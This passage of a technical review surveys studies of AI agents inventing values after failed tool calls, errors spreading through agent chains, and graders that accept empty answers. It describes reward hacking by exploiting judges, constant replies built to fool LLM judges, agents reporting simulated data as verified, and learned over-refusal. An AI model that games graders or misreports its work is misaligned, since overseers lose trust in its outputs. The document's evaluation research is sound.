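The count of conflicts includes remarks about rounding or formatting, so it overstates how often the models detected the false number. The second column avoids this problem because the right value appeared in the reasoning. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results contained a warning. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse, and the figure without it was 1.5%.

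In a test of six models, agents adopted the false numbers 40.2% of the time when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which told the agents to use the tool.

More capable models did somewhat better, but in a smaller test with 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the false answer in 49–59% of the runs in which they received it.

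None of the remedies solved the problem. Telling six models to compare search results with what they already knew reduced their adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered their accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further searches reduced adoption to 70.0% without lowering accuracy. Labelling the false results as having low reliability reduced it to 70.3%. Further training helped little.

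The models may already contain much of the information they need. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of three models could almost perfectly distinguish correct code results from altered ones, but the models' answers often did not reflect that difference.

### Comparing definitions before rates

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, reports a much higher fabrication rate than the other studies of failed tools. Singh gave four models empty, null or malformed replies with a success status, and 56.6% of 396 valid responses treated them as real data. The studies differ in what they tested and in what they counted against the agent:

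| Study | What the tool returned | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | No usable value, with or without an error | Stating a value without a warning, or giving a false reason for refusing | 14.1% |
| Singh | An empty or malformed reply marked as successful | Treating the reply as real data | 56.6% |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | One failed or incomplete reply, with another route available | Giving a wrong or unsupported answer | 5.5–25.9% |
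| *SilentProbe* | No rows, because the service did not recognise the search term | Telling the user that nothing exists | 41% |
| *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* | Incomplete or altered information | Any limitation that nobody disclosed | 46% |
| *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* | A false value in web search results | Giving the false value as the answer | 68.0% |

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* would count the $32,000 total as a fabrication. The ToolUniverse audit would count the missing rows as a silent failure, whatever the agent did with them. Because the two studies count different things, their rates can't rank the agents or show that one kind of tool is five times as dangerous as another.

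The closest comparison is between Singh and *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, because both used replies without a usable value and a prompt with no instructions about them. Excluding the two types of reported error raises the dishonest rate in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* from 10.2% to 13.2%, still far below Singh's 56.6%. Both studies count cases where an agent reads missing data as a real result, so the definitions probably explain little of the gap. Different models and tasks may explain more. In both studies, agents rarely invented a policy to excuse the failure. This happened once in Singh's 396 responses and in fewer than 2% of responses in the other study. Singh found that it became more common when the system prompt contained language about safety.

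These rates come from cases where the researchers caused a failure or where one was likely. The chance that an ordinary answer from an agent is false also depends on how often tools fail. Suppose one call in 200 returns an unusable reply marked as successful, and the agent fabricates an answer in 18.8% of those cases, the Gemini model's average for silent failures when the prompt told it to use the tool's value. About one call in 1,000 would then lead to a fabrication, and an agent that makes 100 independent calls per task would fabricate at least once in about 9% of tasks.

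## How far an error travels through a chain of AI agents

Developers often split a long task among several agents, so that one looks up figures, another calculates with them and a third writes the report. If the first agent fills a gap with an invented figure, the harm depends on whether the others correct it, leave it out or build on it. Engineers studied how errors spread through ordinary software long before language models, and their basic measure is a useful starting point.

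### Error permeability

Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, defined error permeability as the probability that an error at a component's input leads to an error at its output. For input i and output k of a component M:

P(M, i, k) = Pr(error in output k | error in input i)

A value of 0 means no error from that input reaches the output, and a value of 1 means every error does. Engineers can estimate the value by inserting errors and observing the output, without knowing how often errors occur in normal use.

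The probability that an error travels along a whole path is the product of the permeabilities along it. Suppose a reader, an analyst and a writer have permeabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. An error in the reader's input then reaches the final report with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If 2% of inputs contain an error, about 7 reports in 1,000 will contain one.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that an error's chance of passing one component does not depend on whether it passed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and pass each component 20% of the time, while the other half are subtle and always pass. An engineer who tests each component separately on fresh errors will measure a permeability of 0.6 and predict that 0.6³ ≈ 22% of errors get through three components. The true share is 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 50%, because most errors that reach the later components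 are subtle.

In *EPIC*, a longer paper from 2004, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri warned that permeability also depends on the component's workload and the type of error. The office heating controller, for example, would not react to a single reading half a degree too low, but it started the boiler after a -999. A permeability measured with small errors therefore doesn't predict how a component will respond to sentinel values. A permeability of zero also doesn't rule out damage, because an error may stay inside a component without showing in its output.

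The measure is mainly used to decide where to put checks. In *On the Placement of Software Mechanisms for Detection of Data Errors*, the same researchers found that using this kind of analysis to place checks can save memory and running time compared with placing them by experience.

### False figures in a four-agent chain

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed 346 false figures through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

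In the paper's hypothetical example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text because it is consistent. The correct figure would have shown a fall of about 4%.

Singh and Pawar describe this process with a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes "invisible". To measure how often errors escape at each handoff, they added a program that compared the figures in the text with reference values and told the next agent about any that were wrong:

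| Handoff | Caught, of all 346 | Missed ("escape probability") | Still in the text | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | About 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | About 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | About 43% |

The 89.3% is the share of all 346 figures that the program did not catch once they were part of a narrative. Three quarters of them were no longer in the text, because agents had acted on earlier corrections or left figures out, so the 89.3% is not the chance that a false figure in a narrative escapes detection. The last column adjusts for the missing figures, assuming that every figure the program caught was still in the text. With this adjustment, detection still gets harder along the chain, but much less steeply.

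Detection also fell less steeply in a separate test without corrections. GPT-4o, judging the text without the filings, caught 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. A program that had the right values caught 91.9% and 67.1%. Together they caught 76.3% of those in the final report, so most were still detectable.

The model multiplies the escape probabilities to predict a survival rate of 10.6% (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). The measured share of false figures in the final reports was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that the program failed to match because an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

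The independence assumption fits worse than this comparison suggests. Three independent checks would together have missed 10.6% of the figures, but the actual checks missed 23.1%. They caught only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone. All three used the same program, so they tended to miss the same figures. Fewer than 23.1% of the figures survived because some of those missed dropped out of the text or changed along the way.

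The paper recommends a check at the first handoff, then at the second if resources allow, and considers a third rarely worthwhile. The small gain from the later checks supports this. The comparison with a check at the end of the chain is weaker evidence. False figures survived in 60.7% of cases with no check, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with checks at every handoff, but the end check could not correct anything because no agent came after it. A final check that blocked the report or sent it back might have worked much better.

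Early checks also lowered the reports' average score for internal consistency, to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chain with a check at the end. The program rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions, but in 87 of them the next agent removed the false figure without putting in the right one. Such gaps lower the consistency score, while well-written falsehoods do not, so the score probably makes the checks look worse than they were.

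### When later agents correct earlier ones

Errors can also weaken along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three agents answer in turn questions on ten subjects, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims, using reference facts and a language model as judge. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in 250 two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in 250 three-agent chains.

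The researchers also matched individual claims from one answer to the next:

| What happened at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed unnecessarily | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, probably because the agents removed some true statements along with the false ones.

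The order of the models makes the improvement hard to interpret. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The average score for first agents equals GPT-5.3's overall average (0.417564), and the average for third agents equals LLaMA's (0.272413). If LLaMA makes fewer false claims, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another. A separate comparison of six orders suggests that part of the improvement is real. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 scored as the first agent.

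Jamshidi and colleagues also propose an equation for the process:

h(i) = α × h(i - 1) + β × H(p) + random variation

Here h(i) is the error score after agent i, and H(p) is the uncertainty that comes from the original question. If α lies between -1 and 1, the influence of early errors fades. The paper does not estimate α or β from its data, so how well the equation fits is still unknown. The paper also describes chains of five and seven agents and chains with deliberately inserted errors, but gives no results for them.

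These findings are compatible with Singh and Pawar's. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and a model's training often lets it recognise a false statement about DNA. The financial agents saw only the previous agent's text and had no way to know what a company had reported. A missing account balance or sensor reading is more like the company's figure than a fact about DNA, so later agents are less likely to correct the error.

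### Predicting the spread from measurements of single agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA, a model that combines measurements of individual agents into a prediction for the whole system, much as Hiller and colleagues had done for ordinary software. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. A language model then scored how much the two runs differed at each agent's input and output, with separate scores for false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

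REPA then estimates two sets of weights for each agent:

- change in the agent's input = A × changes in the material it receives
- change in the agent's output = M × change in its input

M resembles permeability, but it describes the size of a change rather than the chance of an error, and it allows one kind of error to turn into another. REPA multiplies the weights along each path to the final answer, then adds the products. Suppose a first agent passes on 80% of a change, and the last agent picks up 50% of that directly and another 20% through a third agent. The predicted change in the final answer is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.56, or 56% of the original change.

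Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions, using three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents:

| | REPA | Direct estimate from inserted error to final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) | 0.83–0.85 | 0.36–0.58 |
| Average error (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.22–0.24 | 0.25–0.26 |

REPA is good at ranking situations by how strongly an error affects the final answer, but its estimates of the size of the effect are hardly better than the simpler method's. Across ten subjects, its average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A developer could use it to find the most vulnerable arrangement of agents, but not to calculate how many answers will be wrong. The scoring model also received information about the inserted error, and although it was instructed to ignore that information, this may have influenced the measurements.

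The researchers also found that the loss of accuracy depends on how many agents receive the error. When they put it into input that several agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2–4 points, presumably because the others still had the right information.

In two further tests, Yu and colleagues told selected agents to do no work and output only a placeholder notice that the answer was unavailable. REPA found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only changes in each agent's own output. In the repair test, the notices cut accuracy from 0.32 to about 0.17, and restoring the one agent REPA selected brought it back to 0.31. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the disabled agent was sometimes last in the chain, where no other agent could make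 up for it.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied naturally occurring errors. They drew on 203 runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, from two public collections. They excluded seven very long runs, had the budget to analyse 96 of the rest, and set aside one whose final answer was correct.

The 95 runs are not a random sample. They include 20 pilot runs of varied length and the first batches the researchers completed. The 88 runs from the larger collection do match that collection in typical length. Claude did all the annotation, and no person has checked it. In 52 of those 88 runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of an existing human label. In 37 of the 88, it placed the start earlier than the label, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the mistake.

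Errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. The annotations show a median of five steps between the origin and the visible failure, with a range of two to eight. At each of these steps, an agent reused the wrong information and so had a chance to catch it.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. Most of these agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and continued. One noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

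These figures come only from failed runs, so they can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the collection. That also makes it unsurprising that no response fully removed an error in any of the 95 runs. Measuring the general rate would require a study that included successful runs.

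Wang and colleagues classed the origin of the error as a fabrication in 25 runs. This category includes cases where an agent passed placeholder text, such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY, to a tool that then reported success.

The harness could also produce the false output. The researchers searched the text of all 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, in the larger collection. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and ended the agents' work. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The filter had returned an error code, but the harness turned this into a silent failure. Human annotators blamed an agent rather than the harness in all 25 runs. Those agents may well have made mistakes before the filter ended their work.

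### When a judge counts a warning as an error

An agent can mention a wrong value without accepting it. Suppose a booking agent names Lisbon as the destination, and a planner writes that the booking is for Lisbon but the client asked for Barcelona. A judge that flags every statement contradicting the facts will flag the planner too, even though the planner caught the mistake.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this miscounting distorted an earlier study of three travel-planning agents. In the original June 2026 version, Rodrigues reported that the rate of false statements rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when the agents could read all of each other's outputs, and concluded that errors were spreading. The November version withdraws that conclusion.

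Rodrigues had not saved the full outputs from June, so the re-scoring used a later, unpublished round of the experiment that had shown a similar rise. Three judge models from different companies decided whether each output stated a wrong value as its own or attributed it to another source:

| What counts as an error | Change in the rate when agents read each other's outputs |
|---|---|
| Any mention of a wrong value, original judge | +0.265 |
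| Any mention of a wrong value, new judges | +0.1996 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | +0.2204 |
| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | -0.0208 |

The last two rows add up to the second. The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from -0.0458 to +0.0041, so the result is compatible with no change. The booking agent's two teammates produced 50 of the outputs. By majority vote, the judges found that none of these stated the wrong destination as its own claim and that 49 attributed it to another source.

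The correction also has weaknesses. No human has yet checked the labels, only ten runs with shared outputs support the main result, and the prompts asked agents to point out conflicts. In later trials with 40 runs in each condition, the rate of wrong values that agents stated as their own fell by 0.0505 when both judges had to agree, but rose by 0.0161 when either judge was enough. Some errors may therefore have spread, though far fewer than the original score suggested.

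The same problem could affect other measurements. Singh and Pawar's program searches the text for a number, so it would count a sentence that mentions a false figure only to correct it. This could have made their checks look slightly less effective than they were. Yu and colleagues' method would also count an agent's warning about an error as a difference from the normal run.

### From false facts to placeholders

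Most of these experiments used false facts, not placeholders or empty results:

| Study | What entered the chain | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Altered dollar amounts, percentages and other figures | False facts |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Mostly false or unsupported claims |
| Yu and colleagues, prediction | Inserted false or irrelevant content | Mostly false facts |
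| Yu and colleagues, locating and repairing faults | A notice that the answer was unavailable | Placeholders |
| Wang and colleagues | Whatever went wrong in the runs | Mixed, including placeholders |
| Rodrigues | Wrong travel details in the agents' instructions | Mostly false facts |

A default price or an invented balance looks like any other figure, so it should travel much like Singh and Pawar's altered dollar amounts, which are hard to catch without the right value. Four models that judged the researcher's output without the filings caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are.

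An explicit notice such as "unavailable" is easier to catch until an agent turns it into a number or a sentence, as the logging program did with -999. Singh and Pawar's advice to check at the first handoff therefore seems at least as good for placeholders, although they did not test that.

Multiplying probabilities can also give a rough estimate for placeholders, though later checks may miss the same errors. The developer would multiply the rate at which an agent invents a value after a failed tool call by the chance that each later agent passes the value on. None of these studies measured the chance of passing on a value that began as an empty reply. To measure it, a developer would have to insert empty replies into the actual chain and record the output at each handoff, counting invented values separately from reports that data is missing.

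## Automated graders that accept empty answers

Many chains end with a grader, a program or language model that decides whether a result is good enough. Graders score benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, training in which a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. In self-improving systems, an agent rewrites its own code and keeps a new version only if a grader approves that version's work.

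A grader that passes an empty answer records a failure as a success, and nothing in that record prompts later components to check it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a self-improving system can only tell whether an attempt succeeded through its grader. If the grader has a flaw, the system gets better at exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task.

### A constant reply that beat real answers

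AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge (a 2023 version of GPT-4) compares the tested model's reply with a reference model's and picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. Constant replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the comparisons.

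Another constant reply did much better because it imitated the layout of the form that presents the two answers to the judge. The judge apparently lost track of where the form ended and the answer began. This reply had a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length, and adding a string found by automated trial and error raised it further:

| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
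|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment, which is meant to stop long-winded models from gaining an advantage, raised the short constant reply's win rate above its unadjusted 76.9%.

This is another weakness of in-band signalling, because the answer reaches the judge in the same text as the instructions for judging it. Keeping the exact wording of the form secret offered little protection. With a small Llama model as the judge, the researchers developed a reply using only reworded versions of the form, and it still had a win rate of 92.1% on the original. A filter for improbable text also failed to catch the cheating replies reliably. These replies were deliberate attacks, and a model that had merely failed would be very unlikely to produce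 one.

### Rewards for a colon or an opening phrase

Some judges accept much simpler replies, which a failing model could easily produce. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found this problem when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge was given a question and its correct answer, and had to decide whether the model's reply was correct. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept rewarding them.

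The researchers then tried ten empty replies on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted three of these replies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the average for all ten replies on all five sets:

| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 88.5% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
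| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 24.4% | 21.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.2% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained on empty answers) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An opening phrase may fool a judge because it usually comes before real reasoning, but a blank space contains no such cue. A capable judge may also solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the correct answer and approve the reply without properly reading it. This would fit the results of one test, in which removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error on the arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, however, the error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to assess such answers.

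Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Training on empty answers worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled those sentences as incorrect answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set, producing the judge in the table's last row. The judge also rejected blanks and punctuation, although the added examples were all opening sentences.

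Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only those examples, had an average error of 1.1%. But it accepted a blank space on 11.5% of the open-ended questions, while the new judge's worst result was 2.9%. The extra training did little harm to normal grading. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the new judge scored 0.90 and the earlier one 0.91.

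### Judges in 2026 and the flaws that models exploit

Some current judges still often accept meaningless answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges with 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of them. Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model from the same family, accepted any given string on at most 1.5% of problems, and xVerify, a small model built for grading, on at most 0.4%. A developer who tested Qwen3.6 only with "Thought process:" would have seen an error rate of 3.2% and probably missed the problem with "{".

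A flaw in a judge affects training only if the model sometimes produces the answer that triggers it. Models can discover such answers without help. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a model in training began producing empty symbols and gibberish by itself because its grader rewarded them. Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw a model will exploit first from the "exposure" of each empty answer:

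exposure = answers per training step × share that are this empty answer × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 1% are "{" and the judge accepts 85% of these, the model earns about 2.2 rewards per step from them. If 4% are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 60%, it earns about 6.1. The model will probably learn to exploit "Thought process:" first, even though the judge is more likely to accept "{".

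In 12 of the 36 training runs in the main experiment, models exploited a flaw. The empty answer they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models used an empty answer to exploit a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited a less accurate judge (0.933) this way in only one of three.

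The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and an accepted answer counts for more if most of the others fail. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has a weight of √(7(1 - q)/(8q)), which is about 1.9 when q is 20% and 0.7 when q is 64%. An accepted empty answer therefore gets the most weight on the problems where the model most needs to learn.

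The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. The original model almost never gave empty answers (19 in 174,760), so the researchers first taught it to produce some. In three comparison runs without this step, the model didn't exploit the grader. The model was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Blocking individual strings as they appear looks like a weak remedy. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule against the empty answer that the model had exploited first. The rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300, and then the model mostly used a different empty answer.

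Adding judges can also backfire. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied judges that have no correct answer to compare with. Training a model with the lowest score from three judges as the reward raised the share of its wrong answers that the judges accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its accuracy did not change. In a small check, a judge that committed to its own answer before grading accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, but this method requires a judge that can solve the problem.

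### Passing a test by doing nothing

Even a grader that is a simple program with no language model can pass an empty answer. In τ-bench, a benchmark created by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, agents act as customer service staff for an airline and a shop. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in.

Suppose a customer wants to move a non-refundable ticket from 3 May to 10 May, which the airline's rules forbid. The correct final database is the same as the original one:

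| What the agent does | Date in the database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses | 3 May | Pass |
| Does nothing | 3 May | Pass |
| Tells the customer the date has changed, but leaves it alone | 3 May | Pass |
| Changes the date | 10 May | Fail |

The grader detects only wrong changes, so it cannot distinguish a correct refusal from silence or from a lie to the customer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

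The combined score can therefore rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and the right response to 19 of them is to refuse:

| Agent | Correct refusals | Completed requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working agent | 10 of 19 | 8 of 31 | 36% |
| Agent that does nothing | 19 of 19 | 0 of 31 | 38% |

The working agent helped eight customers and still came second. Subtracting 38 points from every score would not fix this, because a working agent can fail the refusal tasks by making a forbidden change. Reporting scores for the refusal tasks separately from the other tasks would show the difference.

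Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can also pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by printing the whole database, because those tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text from it. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, graded answers with a language model that accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

### Baselines and checks of the final state

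The easiest safeguard is to run a constant-answer baseline, an agent that does nothing or always gives the same answer, and publish its score next to the others. This does not fix the grader, but if the baseline scores 38%, readers can see that an agent scoring 35% did worse than one that did nothing.

Designers can also write tasks that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes newer tasks for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that each leave a measurable change in the system when completed. This removes the loophole but leaves refusals untested, and refusing is an important skill that customer service agents sometimes need. A better test of refusals would also check whether the agent looked up the ticket and gave the customer the right reason.

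According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench still grades airline tasks by the final database and any required text in the reply. An agent that does nothing can therefore pass an airline task that requires no database change and no particular text. For 112 of the shop tasks, the release adds a language model that checks the conversation against written statements, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements to check. An empty list of conditions normally counts as met, as it did for Cloudflare's empty filter, so the other 72 tasks probably still depend on the database alone.

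A final-state check also has to examine the real state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a grader for MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, that searches the transcript for the words "POST request accepted" without checking the live system. Similarly, CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not run it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, and correcting the benchmark's faults reduced the overestimate by 33 points.

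Zhang and colleagues apply these ideas in a system that writes graders automatically. Before accepting a new grader, the system tries it on work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If the grader passes this work, the system has the grader rewritten once. When the database and the transcript disagree, the grader must go by the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. A grader that rejects an empty answer may still accept one that is almost complete, so the researchers also tested the official graders of existing benchmarks on near misses, such as a correct software fix with one line missing.

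Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent than accidental passes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Repeated repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four of the benchmarks.

### The cost of a grader that is too strict

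Graders can also reject good work. The judge of the travel-planning agents, for example, counted warnings about a wrong destination as errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the graders that coding agents wrote without special help rejected correct solutions more often than they accepted wrong ones.

A grader that wrongly rejects correct answers during training can teach a model to give empty ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, and its overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. When Yue and Vance instead used no judge and rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training,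 it scored as well as it did when trained with the correct answers and did not learn to refuse the whole category.

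## Marking and detecting values that carry no information

A grader, or any other component that receives data, can reject an empty answer only if something distinguishes it from a real one. The upstream component is in the best position to mark an empty answer, because it can often detect that it has no result. If it doesn't detect this, or if the mark is lost on the way, the downstream component has to examine the value itself or look for further evidence.

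### Option types and result types

The division function that returns 0 for both 0 ÷ 5 and 5 ÷ 0 looks like this in the programming language Rust, with a caller that uses it to share out a $1,000 bonus:

```
fn divide(a: f64, b: f64) -> f64 {
    if b == 0.0 { 0.0 } else { a / b }
}

let bonus = divide(sales, total) * 1000.0;
```

If `total` is 0, the program sets the bonus to $0 and raises no error.

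An option type holds either a value, written `Some(value)`, or an explicit `None`. The Linux kernel's Rust documentation uses division as its example, with a `divide` function that returns an optional number. The bonus program then becomes:

```
fn divide(a: f64, b: f64) -> Option<f64> {
    if b == 0.0 { None } else { Some(a / b) }
}

let bonus = match divide(sales, total) {
    Some(share) => share * 1000.0,
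    None => return Err("no sales to share out"),
};
```

The function now returns `Some(0.0)` for 0 ÷ 5 and `None` for 5 ÷ 0. The caller can no longer write `divide(sales, total) * 1000.0`, because Rust does not allow arithmetic on a number that may be missing. The program also won't compile if the caller handles `Some` but not `None`. The programmer therefore has to decide, before the program runs, what it should do when there is no result.

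Option types can also distinguish a blank value from an omitted one. In Cloudflare's server, an option type would have represented a blank `pending_delete` as `Some("")` and an omitted one as `None`, and the server could have rejected the blank.

A result type holds either a value or an error with a reason, such as "sensor disconnected" or "price feed down". The reason helps the caller choose between trying again and giving up.

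These types force the programmer to choose what happens when a result is missing, but the programmer can still choose badly. The shortcut `divide(sales, total).unwrap_or(0.0)` replaces a missing result with 0, which restores the original problem. Another shortcut, `unwrap()`, crashes the program when the result is missing, much as Google's blank policy fields crashed Service Control. Both shortcuts are easy to find in the code. The types also exist only inside a program, so a `None` may still reach another program as a null and then become a 0.

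Some formats depend on sentinel values. In the language C, a character with the value 0 marks the end of a text. MITRE's *CWE-464*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that builds a four-character text and takes the third character from the user's input. If that character has the value 0, the program prints only the first two characters. MITRE recommends checking input for the sentinel, which would also have stopped Droogie from registering "NULL" as a number plate. It also warns that a parsing function may return the sentinel value when it fails, so programmers should check for parsing errors too.

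### Refusal and error fields for language models

Interfaces for language models now have separate fields for some failures. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's reply fit a schema, a machine-readable form that the developer supplies. A safety refusal may not fit the schema, so it arrives in a field named `refusal`, which a program can check before it reads any data.

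Every field in the form is compulsory, but the developer can allow null. For the undated contract, a field that accepts "a year or null" would give the model an alternative to guessing 2024. Developers can easily forget this. One of OpenAI's sample forms, for weather data, allows null for the unit but requires the temperature to be a number from -130 to 130. Those limits exclude -999, but a model with no reading still has to supply a temperature.

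OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate values if the input is unrelated to the form, and suggests telling the model to return empty values or a specific sentence in such cases. A specific sentence is another sentinel value, so null is safer if a program reads the reply. The model fills in the fields in the order of the form, so a developer can put a status field before the value. This should work much like the status line that made Gemini's answers more honest.

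Anthropic's interface has a `stop_reason` field that records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and a related page, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, show that the field covers only some of the ways a reply can go wrong:

| What happened | How a program can tell |
|---|---|
| The reply reached its length limit | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` |
| A safety classifier blocked the reply | `stop_reason` is `refusal` |
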